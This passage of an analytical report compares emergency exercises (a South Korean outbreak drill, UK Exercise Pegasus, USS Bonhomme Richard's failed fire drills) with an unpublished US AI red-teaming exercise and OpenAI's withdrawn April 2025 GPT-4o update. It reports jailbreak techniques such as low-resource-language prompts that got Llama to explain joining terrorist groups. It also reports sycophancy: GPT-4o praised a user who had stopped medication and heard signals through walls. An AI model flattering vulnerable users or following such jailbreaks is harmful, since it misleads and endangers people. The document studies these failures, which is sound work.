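- By 31 January they had a faster test specific to the new virus, which the agency had adapted from one on the World Health Organization's website.

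Reuters saw a government document with slightly different dates, in which the method was ready on 4 January and testing began on the 9th. By either account, the test was first used less than four weeks after the exercise. In RNZ's *South Korean emergency exercise led to faster Covid-19 response* (2020), which carries the Reuters story, Lee Sang-won, one of the experts who led the exercise, said it had saved a lot of time but called the choice of scenario "blind luck".

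He was too modest. The task force chose a coronavirus because SARS and MERS were both caused by coronaviruses, and it set the outbreak in China because several new viruses had recently emerged there. The luck was mostly in the timing, since the exercise would have come too late to help if the pandemic had begun a month earlier.

The exercise was also completely scripted. The organisers had decided in advance that the laboratory would identify the virus and that the outbreak would then end, so this success was no evidence that the KCDC could handle a real outbreak. But a script was good enough for going through the procedure step by step and looking for what was missing, which was what the participants were there to do. The evidence that the correction worked came from the case of the woman at Incheon airport.

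Much of South Korea's later success had causes other than the exercise. *Ten decisive scenes in the COVID-19 epidemic of South Korea* (Hwang, 2020) reports that health officials met representatives of more than 20 medical companies at Seoul's main railway station on 27 January. The government approved the first commercial test on 7 February under emergency rules. By 9 March, 118 laboratories, most of them in hospitals, could run about 20,000 tests a day. Testing on that scale, which the exercise had not dealt with, depended on the laboratory network and on the agency's willingness to share its methods with private companies. Public Health England had been reluctant to involve such companies.

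Brookings (2021) reports that new cases in South Korea peaked at 851 on 3 March 2020, then stayed below 100 a day from mid-March to mid-August. Testing, contact tracing and quarantine all contributed, and nobody has separated out the effect of the December exercise. Most of the claims for its value come from people who ran it. The safest conclusion is that the exercise gave the country a working test some days or weeks sooner.

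The South Korean drill also gave its participants a much easier job than Cygnus did. The people who noticed the gap ran the laboratories that could fill it, so they did not have to persuade another department or ask a minister for money. Cygnus exposed a shortage of care home places, which no laboratory could have solved in three weeks. Exercise Alice is a better comparison. Its participants had asked for a briefing paper on South Korea and a test that could be scaled up, and the health department could have assigned both jobs the same afternoon.

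### Exercise Pegasus and the promised report

Hallett recommended in July 2024 that the four governments hold a pandemic exercise together at least every three years, with outside experts to challenge the planning. After any civil emergency exercise, they should publish a report within three months and, within six, an action plan listing which body will take each step. The only exception would be for national security. The deadlines are meant to give the public a report to read and dates to hold ministers to, which it lacked after Cygnus.

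The first big exercise after her report was Exercise Pegasus. The government described it as the largest pandemic simulation in British history, with every department taking part (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Its main days were 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025. The simulated virus was a new enterovirus from a fictional island, according to a ministerial statement (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis.

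The design corrected the main faults of Cygnus. The disease was not influenza, and participants had to respond to its emergence and try to contain it before coping with mass illness. The government planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for summer 2026.

Publication has been slower than Hallett wanted. Live play ended on 5 November 2025, according to *Disease Control*, a written answer by the health minister Dalton (2025). Counting from that date, the report was due in early February 2026 and the action plan in early May. A minister told the Lords in January that the report would come out in winter, after the recovery phase, and the UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* gives the date as winter 2026. In early December 2026, 13 months after live play ended, the full report did not appear to have been published.

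The recovery phase is no reason to hold back what the first three phases of Pegasus showed about containment. The government can say that it is not yet late by its own timetable, and that one report on all four phases will be more useful than two. It also used early findings from Pegasus in the new strategy, which finally replaced the one from 2011. But if a new virus had appeared in the summer of 2026, councils and care homes would have had only those early findings to work with, unless the government had shared more with them privately.

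People outside government can now follow some of the work. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) links to a public dashboard on the inquiry's recommendations, and officials updated the dashboard in late November 2026. In its January 2026 progress update, *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026), the Scottish Government announced a "Cold Case" review, in which officials will check whether anyone dealt with the problems identified in old debrief reports.

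## USS Bonhomme Richard: fourteen failed fire drills in a row

A warship's crew practises firefighting all year and can repeat a failed drill within days, whereas a pandemic exercise as large as Cygnus happens once every few years. Between 28 December 2019 and 22 February 2020, the emergency teams of USS Bonhomme Richard, an American amphibious assault ship, failed eleven fire drills in a row. Investigators later found no sign that anyone had scheduled extra drills in response.

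On 12 July 2020 a real fire broke out while the ship was under repair in San Diego. It burned for more than four days and caused over $3 billion in damage, and the Navy sold the wreck for scrap. Vice Admiral Scott Conn's team interviewed more than 375 people for the U.S. Navy's *Command Investigation into the Facts and Circumstances Surrounding the Fire* (2021), the main account of the drills and the fire.

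### The ship in July 2020

Bonhomme Richard had been in maintenance for 19 months. Scaffolding stood on the upper vehicle deck, and contractors' cables and hoses ran through doorways that the crew would need to close in a fire. Sailors had just begun to move back aboard from a barge. The fire started on the lower vehicle deck, which held three fuelled vehicles and dozens of large cardboard containers full of equipment.

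The ship had 216 fire stations, where sailors connect hoses to the water supply. The crew had listed 187 of them as inactive, which meant nobody was testing or maintaining them. Some may still have worked, and the ship's leaders believed they all did. But the three stations nearest the fire were useless. One had a disconnected hose and another had no hose. The third had two hoses, but one led to equipment outside the hull and somebody had cut the other.

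Bonhomme Richard also had firefighting foam sprinklers. In April 2020 the crew brought part of the system back into service, because Navy rules required working fire protection while the ship took on more than 900,000 gallons of fuel. Sailors certified maintenance checks on the system that they had not completed. Afterwards, few people aboard knew which parts of it worked.

### Twelve minutes to reach the fire

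In port, the sailors on duty each day include an emergency team, which should start fighting a fire within 12 minutes. The team aims to get agent (water or foam) onto the seat of the fire, where it is burning. Bonhomme Richard had eight teams, and each was supposed to hold a fire drill every 60 days and needed 80 per cent to pass.

Assessors from outside the ship watched four drills between October 2018 and July 2019. Navy trainers ran the first. The Southwest Regional Maintenance Center, the Navy office that supervised the repairs, was responsible for the other three.

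| Drill | Time before the crew fought the fire | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | More than 12 minutes | 69 per cent, a fail |
| 23 January 2019 (practice) | More than 36 minutes, including 15 to announce the fire | None given |
| 31 January 2019 | 14 minutes | Satisfactory |
| 23 July 2019 | 16 minutes in the assessors' summary, 23 in their timeline | 95.83 per cent, satisfactory |

These generous grades helped delay the next drill, which the crew was due to hold with outside firefighters in November 2019. The ship's fire safety council, which included the maintenance center's fire safety officers and one of the ship's officers, postponed it until February because it considered the earlier drills successful. In February the council postponed it again, until April, partly because of the past scores. The Navy then paused such drills because of Covid-19, and the crew never held it. Nobody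 was required to tell the maintenance center's headquarters about the delays.

The crew's own drills went badly that winter. After each one, the duty fire marshal gave a score sheet to a chief petty officer, who recorded the score in a training database and briefed the damage control assistant (the officer in charge of firefighting) and the executive officer (the ship's second-in-command).

The captain and the executive officer told investigators that they had not known about the eleven failures. The chief engineer said that written critiques went straight to those two officers, bypassing him. The damage control assistant said that his deputy had often complained about the quality of the drills from March onwards, and that he had raised the subject with both officers and the chief engineer. They may all have been telling the truth as they remembered it, since a colleague's remark that the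 drills are poor is easier to forget than a written record of eleven failures.

The database held the equivalent of that sheet, which marked a team red until it passed. By April 2020, two teams had been red for 106 days. But a red mark did not require anyone to stop the repairs or retrain the crew. The surface fleet had minimum safety standards, called redlines, but they did not cover ships in maintenance until September 2020. The rules also did not require another outside assessment of the crew's own emergency teams until the maintenance period ended.

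The ship had also entered only three duty sections in the database, which made it appear to need fewer drills. Investigators had reported the same loophole after a 2018 fire on the destroyer USS Oscar Austin, and had recommended reviewing the drill requirements for ships in maintenance.

Failed drills had become ordinary for the crew, which failed 16 of its 37 recorded drills in the year before the fire. Different teams failed on different days, so each failure may have looked like one team's bad day.

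The U.S. Navy's investigators wrote in their summary that the crew had missed the time standard 14 times in a row before the fire. Press accounts repeat this figure, but it conflicts with the detailed findings. Three teams passed drills in April 2020 and again in early June, and all three score sheets from June show full marks for starting to fight the fire within 12 minutes. The investigators may have added the three graded drills in the table to the eleven winter failures, but this is a guess.

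The later passes were weak evidence that the crew had improved. Sailors mostly walked through the drills and only pretended to put on breathing apparatus. Several said they had rehearsed in the exact place where the drill would happen. The scenario was always a fire in one of three sleeping compartments, so the drills left out the harder problems, as Japan's nuclear drills did.

### The real fire

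Just after eight on that Sunday morning, a sailor noticed white haze near the ramp to the lower vehicle deck. She smelled no smoke and went on to her sleeping quarters, according to Marine Corps Times' *USS Bonhomme Richard fire spread wildly due to ‘repeated failures,’ investigation finds*. After others reported smoke, at least ten minutes passed before anyone announced a fire. The officer on watch thought there might be a harmless explanation and sent people to look. Others said they had learned in training not to announce a fire until they had seen it. The drills had therefore taught the crew to delay, and no one had corrected this after the delay at the January 2019 practice.

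About 138 of the more than 1,000 crew were aboard. Six members of the emergency team did not know their assigned jobs on the duty list. The officer in charge of the ship that morning, the same deputy who had complained about the drills, was on his first day in the role. Three more experienced officers in his section had not been required to stay aboard.

Sailors went down towards the fire without protective clothing or water. More than 20 minutes after the first report of smoke, two of them got close enough to see its glow, then turned back. The investigators concluded that a properly dressed team with a working hose could have attacked the fire then. This is the best evidence that better training might have saved the ship, although the hose would have had to come from further away. A drill on the vehicle deck with real hoses would probably also have exposed the useless fire stations.

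Nobody organised an effort to set fire boundaries either. Sailors set these by closing doors and hatches around a fire and cooling the surfaces next to it so that it cannot spread. At the January 2019 drill, the assessors had rated the knowledge of the sailors who set boundaries as "very low". On the day of the fire, most did not know how to disconnect the contractors' lines that held the hatches open.

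The crew had not practised using the foam for over a year. A button near the ramp might have released it, but none of the sailors investigators interviewed had thought of pressing it. Nobody can be sure it would have worked, because of the false maintenance records. The foam would also have covered only the port side of the deck, and the fire began on the starboard side. A separate Navy engineering review still judged that foam would probably have had a significant effect.

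Firefighters from the naval base arrived shortly after 8:30. Their last recorded visit to the ship had been for the January 2019 drill. Their hoses did not fit the ship's connections, and they ran them a long way through the hangar, although a door in the ship's side was much closer to the fire. Many sailors assumed that the base's firefighters had taken charge, and stopped trying to fight the fire themselves.

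Nearly an hour after the fire began, a team briefly opened a hose to cool the air, but withdrew when one firefighter's air supply ran low. City firefighters arrived with radios that didn't work with the base's. At 9:44 somebody cut the electricity to the rear of the ship, probably on the orders of the duty officer, who thought the fire was electrical. The power cut stopped the ship's only working fire pumps. The fire chiefs pulled everyone out shortly after 10:30, and at 10:50 an explosion shook the ship. Nobody got water or foam onto the seat of the fire that day.

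### The rules written after USS Miami

The Navy had lost a ship to a preventable fire eight years earlier. On 23 May 2012 a shipyard worker set fire to the submarine USS Miami during repairs at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in Maine. A review panel examined how this could happen in a shipyard with fire prevention programmes and equipment. The admiral who responded to its findings blamed the Navy for accepting a lower margin of safety whenever a ship went in for industrial work.

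In February 2014 the Navy issued a fire safety manual for ships under repair, known as the 8010 Manual. It created the fire safety councils and required the regular drills with outside firefighters that Bonhomme Richard's council later postponed. The Navy had written it quickly, with naval shipyards and submarines in mind, and only later extended it to surface ships. Bonhomme Richard's captain had not read all of it, and his executive officer thought it was meant for smaller fires.

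The submarine force did better, and its own review of the Miami reforms found that submarine fire safety had improved considerably. The reviewers thought compliance with the manual was excellent in government-owned shipyards but ranged from good to problematic elsewhere. Cost may be part of the reason. One private yard estimated that complying with key chapters would cost about $1.5 million, and another estimated about $73 million. The reviewers finished their work before the Bonhomme Richard fire and recommended closing the file on Miami. Their report was signed on 16 July 2020, the day the Navy declared the Bonhomme Richard fire out.

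The Miami panel had also asked for clear rules on who commands the response to a fire on a non-nuclear ship. Officials circulated a draft in 2015, let it lapse when responsibility moved between offices, revived it in 2017 and published it in November 2018. An auditor in 2019 could have marked the recommendation complete, but when Bonhomme Richard caught fire, the commanders of the ship, the base, the maintenance center and the local strike group were all unfamiliar with the new rules. It took the fleets until December 2020 to formally designate the area commanders that the rules required.

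### Everybody's ship

Navy regulations make a captain absolutely responsible for the ship, so on paper the drill problem clearly belonged to Bonhomme Richard's captain. In New Orleans before Katrina, by contrast, nobody had the job of providing buses.

Several organisations shared the work. A private company, NASSCO, carried out the repairs and stored its materials aboard. The maintenance center supervised NASSCO, the base supplied firefighters, and an amphibious squadron and the Pacific surface force oversaw the ship. The crew and the contractor both wrongly believed that a compartment belonged to the contractor while work went on there, so neither took charge of the combustible material piling up. The Navy's official list of commands did not define who supervised a ship in maintenance, and many senior leaders told investigators that supervision depended largely on personalities.

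The U.S. Navy's investigators concluded that the ship's leaders, the maintenance center, the squadron and the surface force should all have noticed the poor drills and acted. Each could find a reason to leave the problem to somebody else. This divided responsibility better explains the lack of outside pressure than the captain's own inaction, because he could have ordered repeat drills in January 2020 without asking any of the others.

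### Fifteen events in twelve years

In January 2021 the Navy's vice chief ordered the fleet commanders to look for patterns across ships. Their report, the U.S. Navy's *Major Fires Review* (2021), compared 15 events between May 2008 and July 2020. Fourteen were fires, and the other involved a ship whose fire protection fell well short of the rules. Thirteen happened during maintenance, and eleven happened outside normal working hours, when only a reduced crew was aboard.

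The reviewers found that training prepared crews well for fires at sea but poorly for fires in port. Several crews relied on occasional outside certification and neglected practice in between. Three major fires had occurred in 30 years in one compartment on a class of cruiser, and the fleet had not carried out two significant earlier recommendations.

Changes to manuals and procedures were the most common corrective action, making up 35 per cent of those recommended. The reviewers thought most of these changes were sound, but many crews did not know about them and supervisors did not enforce them. No single organisation was responsible for both collecting fire lessons and checking that ships had acted on them.

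The weaknesses of Bonhomme Richard's crew were widespread, though the ship may have been in unusually bad condition. In September 2020 the surface fleet began unannounced inspections. On the first 17 ships, inspectors commonly found emergency team members who did not know they were on the duty list, and sailors who could not disconnect temporary lines. These inspections are more helpful here than a study of ships that burned, which cannot show how common the same faults are on other ships.

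### The dispute over blame

Federal fire investigators concluded that the fire was arson, and the Navy charged a junior sailor, Ryan Sawyer Mays. A court-martial acquitted him on 30 September 2022. His lawyers had argued that lithium-ion batteries or faulty vehicles stored on the deck might have started the fire accidentally. ProPublica called the evidence of arson scant and reported that the Navy had told Conn's team to accept the criminal investigators' view of how the fire started. More than three years after the acquittal, GAO's *Navy Ship Maintenance* (2025) still attributed the fire to arson by a crew member.

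The crew was equally unprepared for arson and for a battery fire, so the cause makes little difference to how the drills should be judged. It does matter for preventing the next fire, because rules on storing batteries would not prevent arson.

Conn's team recommended that the Navy consider action against 36 people, according to the U.S. Navy's *Navy releases extensive Bonhomme Richard fire report, Major Fires Review* (2021). By ProPublica's count, the investigators said that the actions of 17 people had led directly to the loss of the ship and that 17 others, including five admirals, had contributed to it. TribLive reported that the first group included the captain, the executive officer, the senior enlisted sailor and the head of the maintenance center. The commander of the Pacific Fleet was to decide whether to punish serving members of the Navy.

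A former frigate captain, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2024, attributed the root causes to the crew. He recalled that daily drills were essential under his command and that duty officers were expected to watch and evaluate them. He has a point, because the crew could have held realistic drills without new rules or equipment. But outsiders had scored a drill at 95.83 per cent even though the crew took at least 16 minutes to fight the fire. A captain who relied on that score would have had some reason to think his ship was safe.

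### Have the reforms worked?

Since October 2020, surface ships in maintenance have had to report the results of the 8010 Manual's fire drills, and any corrective actions, to the surface force commanders within 24 hours. The Navy also decided to test and certify crews as they entered maintenance, according to Defense One's *Navy Seeks To Improve Firefighting After ‘Preventable’ Bonhomme Richard Disaster*. The Navy set up a Learning to Action Board, which first met in October 2021, to follow up the recommendations from both reports. The board is supposed to check that each change is still in force and works as intended, which is close to the strict definition of a lesson learned.

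The Navy's progress was uneven at first. GAO's *Navy Ship Fires* (2023) found that the Navy still had no consistent process for collecting, analysing and sharing lessons from fires. It also found no Navy-wide standard for judging whether fire training worked, so generous grading remained possible. Safety records showed more than 1,100 fire incidents on ships between May 2012 and September 2022, many of them minor, and Task & Purpose reported that crews had left many other fires undocumented.

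GAO reported that, as of December 2025, no Navy ship in maintenance had had a major fire since Bonhomme Richard, and it gave the Navy's reforms part of the credit. Such fires had previously happened about once a year, so more than five years without one is unlikely to be luck alone. However, the improvement may owe more to tidier ships and safer welding than to better firefighting. No duty crew has since had to show that it can control a major fire, which Bonhomme Richard's crew could not do.

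GAO also found that the offices responsible for fire safety were understaffed. New guidelines call for one full-time fire safety officer for each major maintenance period, according to The Maritime Executive. The Navy sends contractors formal requests to correct safety violations, and had issued a severe one before the Bonhomme Richard fire, but contractors can still fail repeatedly without financial penalty. The Navy's plans for the six ships that GAO examined included no fines for contractors who broke safety standards. The Navy accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, including one to add safety standards to those plans.

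## A US government AI red-teaming exercise whose report was not published

The Navy published its investigation of the Bonhomme Richard fire, including the failed drills, so outsiders can compare its later reforms with what went wrong. They can't make that comparison for an AI exercise that the US government helped run in October 2024, because the testers' report hasn't been published. The testers reportedly found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave.

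The exercise took place over two days in Arlington, Virginia, during CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security. The organisers were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that runs public tests of AI.

### Thirty testers and four products

Any adult living in the United States could try to qualify for the exercise. *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (Axios, 2024) announced that the first round would be online and that companies were invited to donate access to their AI tools for office work. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' own paper, reports that 457 people enrolled. The 30 highest scorers went to Arlington.

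One of the 30 testers, a humanities PhD, describes the event in the blog post *Red Teaming 2*. Testers often needed no technical skill, because a well-chosen request in ordinary language could get round a safeguard. The PhD talked to officials from the federal cybersecurity agency, the White House science office and NIST, and to engineers from Meta and Microsoft.

Four companies supplied the targets. Meta offered Llama, a language model that anyone can download and run. Synthesia offered a tool that makes videos of a lifelike avatar reading a script. Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco, supplied a security system, and Anote supplied an AI modelling platform.

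The testers worked in two teams. They tried to make each product produce harmful output in six risk categories taken from AI 600-1, a NIST document that lists the risks of generative AI and suggests ways to measure and manage them. They also had to judge whether AI 600-1 was useful for this kind of testing.

### What the number 139 means

The figure of 139 comes from an August 2025 WIRED article, which The Decoder summarises in *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. In one example, testers got Llama to explain how to join terrorist groups by asking in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other systems gave out personal data or advice on cyberattacks.

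Neither The Decoder nor the organisers' paper explains how the figure of 139 was reached. The counting method matters because one trick that works in four languages, as in the Llama example, could count once or four times. It is also unclear whether "new" meant new to the testers, to the companies or to the whole field.

A similar exercise in Singapore produced a much higher count, with 54 experts recording 1,335 successful attempts to draw cultural stereotypes out of language models in half a day. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran it with Humane Intelligence in November and December 2024. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* stresses the need for written guidance and trained annotators to decide what counts as harmful. Even trained people can find this hard. In a separate NIST pilot, annotators judging whether a system had broken its rules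 answered "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 judgements (NIST, 2025).

A count of successes also means little without the number of attempts. Only Synthesia seems to have given that number for Arlington. Its head of security, Martin Tschammer, wrote that testers made more than 40 attempts to create avatars. Some testers combined one person's face with another's voice, and others fed stock footage into the webcam. According to Synthesia, its system blocked every attempt to copy someone without consent. The testers also submitted more than 75 scripts for harmful videos, and one got through, a confusing script about sunlight and cancer that ChatGPT had written.

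If Synthesia's figures are right, either nearly all of the 139 methods worked on the other three products, or the testers counted as successes some attempts that Synthesia considered blocked. The answer is presumably in the unpublished report.

### Categories that did not fit the tests

According to The Decoder, the testers found some of the categories in AI 600-1 too vague to use, but it does not say which ones.

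Synthesia's avatar tests came under "Human-AI configuration", which the company describes as covering poor interactions between a system and its user. But the victim of a deepfake need not be the user. The tests of harmful scripts came under "Information integrity", which concerns false or misleading information that somebody spreads on purpose. They covered scams and medical advice, which fit, but also threats, hatred and illegal goods, which often do not involve false information. With headings this loose, two testers could file the same failure in different places, and nobody could compare the totals for different products.

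Kennedy and colleagues mention a related criticism, that popular lists of AI risks are too general for most tests because harm depends on where a system will be used and who will use it. However, they present this as a problem the exercise set out to address. Their paper does not report what the testers concluded about AI 600-1.

Singapore's organisers handled the problem by holding workshops before testing began. Experts from each of nine countries chose the three kinds of bias that most concerned them and described how these showed up locally. This takes longer than using a ready-made list, but it gives testers something specific to look for.

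### Why the report may have stayed unpublished

In September 2025, a participant complained in the blog post *unofficial publication* (2025) that the report they had helped write had never been published. The participant noted that "it was January 2025", the month Donald Trump returned to office, but did not explicitly say why the report was unpublished.

Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the findings were held back to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration. One anonymous participant suspected hostility to topics related to diversity, equity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government had become more interested in whether AI could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. NIST and its parent, the Department of Commerce, declined to comment.

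The political explanation is plausible but unproven. It rests on unnamed sources, and The Decoder's summary mentions no written order or e-mail. A former NIST employee told WIRED that it had been "very difficult" to release such studies under President Biden, and compared this to the political suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. The report may therefore have been hard to publish even before the election.

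If the sources are right, NIST officials withheld the report because they feared how their next superiors would react. Nobody had to order this, so it may have left no record. Japan's nuclear regulator had similarly resisted wider evacuation zones, in its case for fear of unsettling local residents.

Their guess would have been only partly right. The Trump administration's AI action plan of July 2025 called for the same kind of red teaming the testers had done, but it also required NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. A report that used the old categories would probably have been awkward for the new administration, even though its method was welcome.

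Publishing the report could have embarrassed the companies too. They had volunteered their products, and a public list of failures might have discouraged other companies from doing the same. None of the accounts gives this as the reason for withholding the report. Still, any tester who depends on volunteers faces this problem, because the companies with the most to hide can decline to take part.

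### What has come out since

In November 2025, NIST published a different report on AI testing that is easy to mistake for the unpublished one. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot of NIST's ARIA programme for evaluating AI. The online round that selected the Arlington testers was part of this pilot. The Decoder calls the Arlington event part of ARIA as well, but the event and the pilot used different products and tasks.

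| | ARIA pilot | Arlington exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Seven applications from five organisations | Products from four companies |
| Red teamers' tasks | Extract television spoilers, unsuitable recipes and false travel information | Produce harmful output in six risk categories from AI 600-1 |
| Report | Published in November 2025 | Not published |

The pilot's tasks were deliberately mild. A television spoiler stood in for information that a system should keep secret, such as personal data or dangerous instructions, so NIST could publish examples of the tests without teaching anyone to do harm.

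In the *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024), NIST had also committed in advance to a report that would name every participating organisation, and had barred participants from making claims about their performance. In the published report, the example results refer to "Application A", "Application B" and "Application C". Readers can learn from the scores without knowing whose product did badly. In September 2026, NIST followed the report with a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations.

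Much less is available about Arlington. Kennedy and colleagues presented their paper at a workshop of the same conference a year after the exercise. In it they describe the aims and procedure and promise to discuss "scientifically significant results", but they report none, so people who heard the talk may know more than readers do. They also refer to an "undisclosed U.S. government partner", although Axios had named NIST before the exercise and Synthesia had done so a month after it.

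Synthesia published its own results on 28 November 2024, with a headline about how well its systems had withstood the test. It later cited the exercise as external validation in *Introducing Futuresafe, our new responsible creation report*. The ARIA pilot's rules would have forbidden this. Because the full report was not published, the most detailed public results come from a company that reported its own systems did well, and customers cannot compare its product with the other three.

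Other government exercises have produced public findings. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the executive summary of a report on a 2023 event at a hacking conference, where participants attacked eight language models. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation later published lessons from a competition to attack AI agents, in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. So neither NIST nor the second Trump administration has kept all red-teaming results private.

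### Who received the findings, and who did not

The developers probably lost the least from the report not being published. Company representatives attended the exercise, and Synthesia clearly received its results, because it passed the video it had missed to its moderation and engineering teams. This is the clearest evidence of follow-up, but it shows only that people who could correct the weakness learned of it. Synthesia did not describe a finished fix or a retest. The public accounts do not document a fix for Llama or the other two products either, though the companies may have made some without announcing them.

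Private disclosure works well for a product like Synthesia's, which runs on the company's own computers, because one improvement to the filter reaches every customer. Llama is harder to fix because other companies download copies and build products on them. Meta can train the next version to refuse in Gujarati, but it can't retrieve the copies already in use. The companies running those copies have to add their own safeguards, so they need to know which languages the model is weak in.

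Some of them could have learned part of this from Singapore, whose government published the results of its exercise in February 2025 and named the models tested, including a version of Llama. Of the successful attempts, 69.4 per cent were in regional languages and the rest in English. IMDA warned that the testers' language skills had influenced the split, and the exercise covered stereotypes, not terrorism. Still, the results gave developers who read them good reason to check safeguards in languages other than English.

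IMDA planned to build automated tests from the Singapore data and shared its method so that others could repeat the work. It held another challenge in 2026, on leaks of private data from AI applications, with more than 80 participants from 14 countries, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*. Publication does not guarantee that lessons are learned, and it is not known whether the developers fixed the biases found in 2024.

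Government agencies could also have used the Arlington results when choosing office software. The US Defense Department expected another Humane Intelligence exercise, on medical uses of AI, to yield data for evaluating future vendors and tools, according to CDO Magazine.

Of everything in the report, the criticism of AI 600-1 is the hardest to justify keeping private. NIST could revise its own document without publishing the criticism, but companies and other testers were using the same categories. A warning about the vague ones would have saved them trouble without helping an attacker. The changes that the action plan ordered concern politically disputed terms and would not make the vague categories clearer.

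### What testers should keep back

There is a good case for withholding some of the rest, because a prompt that makes a model explain how to join a terrorist group works for anyone who copies it, and a fix may take months. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published samples of testers' prompts on subjects such as hate speech but few specific examples about weapons. Sarah Shoker, a research scientist at the company, said the aim was "to balance informing good-faith readers without informing bad actors", quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023).

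AI testers had no common practice to follow. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, found that red-teaming exercises differed in how their results fed into reporting, disclosure and repairs. In conventional computer security, a widely used compromise is to tell the manufacturer about a flaw privately, allow time for a repair, and then publish. The Arlington organisers could similarly have published the number of attempts, the types of failure and the criticism of AI 600-1 straight away, and held back the working prompts.

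This would not have removed the political risk, if that was the real obstacle, because the subject matter itself may have been sensitive. But it would have made it harder to justify withholding the whole report on security grounds. By now the prompts have probably lost most of their value to both attackers and defenders, because the companies have had two years to replace the products.

Government testing has since moved on to more dangerous abilities. The Spectator's *America’s lead over China in the AI race is fragile* reported that the largest American AI companies reviewed a largely classified testing framework in August 2026. The framework would give the government 30 days to examine new models before release and test how well they can break into computers. Officials call it completely voluntary, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN 79*. Secrecy is easier to defend for these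 tests than for a test of office software. But if the testers found a serious problem and the company released the model anyway, the public might not find out.

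## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: testers' doubts that did not stop a release

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. Some of the company's expert testers had felt the new version was slightly off. Users soon complained that it flattered them absurdly, and within days OpenAI withdrew it. Nobody has published the Arlington testers' report, but OpenAI explained what its testers had noticed and why it released the update anyway.

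Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Another user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT told the user it was "proud" of them for saying so, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025).

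### What researchers already knew

Researchers had been measuring sycophancy since 2022. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) summarises the early work. Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. Sharma and colleagues then checked five AI assistants for replies that matched the user's views or copied their mistakes.

The second study also pointed to preference models as a cause. These programs predict which of two answers people will like better, and developers often use them to train chatbots. Sharma and colleagues tested preference models on 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that only volcanoes form mountains. The models sometimes scored a well-written answer that confirmed the misconception higher than a correct one.

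OpenAI's Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, included the instruction "don't be sycophantic". But the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although other researchers had published suitable test questions.

### From test version to withdrawal

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had built many versions of the update and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, in which some users get a new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Staff came to call the winning version HH. It still had to pass a "vibe check", in which Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, talked to it and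 judged how it came across.

Most of the dates that follow come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of its two accounts.

- **Thursday 24 April.** OpenAI begins to release HH.
- **Friday 25 April.** The release is complete. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announces that the update has improved the model's intelligence and personality.
- **Sunday 27 April.** After two days of complaints, staff conclude that the model is not behaving as they want. Late that night they change its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery.
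- **Monday 28 April.** OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours.
- **Tuesday 29 April.** The company publishes its first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and blames too much attention to short-term feedback.
- **Friday 2 May.** It publishes the second account, which describes the tests and the decision to release.

Willison (2025), a software blogger, called the first account "relatively thin". He was delighted with the second, which reminded him of a good engineering report on a service outage.

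### The evidence for and against release

| Evidence before release | Result | Could it stop the release? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluations, mostly of harm by malicious users | HH was among the highest scorers | Yes |
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | OpenAI mentions no such rule |
| A/B tests with a small share of users | Users preferred HH and were likelier to return daily | OpenAI mentions no such rule |
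| Expert testers' impressions | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off | Only by persuading the people who decided |
| A test of sycophancy | None existed in the release process | No |

Most of the evidence favoured release, but the A/B tests were a poor check for this fault. They measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and how often people came back, and a flattering model tends to do well on all of these. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up ratings to train HH, so the tests partly measured whether that training had raised them.

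OpenAI and some of its employees give different accounts of how clear the testers' warning was. The company wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem there but did not put it in the formal test results. In that case, the team noticed the problem before the release but recorded it in a place that the people approving the update did not have to check.

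### Who could have stopped it

In its account of the decision, OpenAI says only that "we decided to launch the model". The New York Times reported that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but did not name the person who gave final approval. Georgetown Law still listed that person's identity as an open question in July 2025. Presumably Turley or someone above him could have delayed the release.

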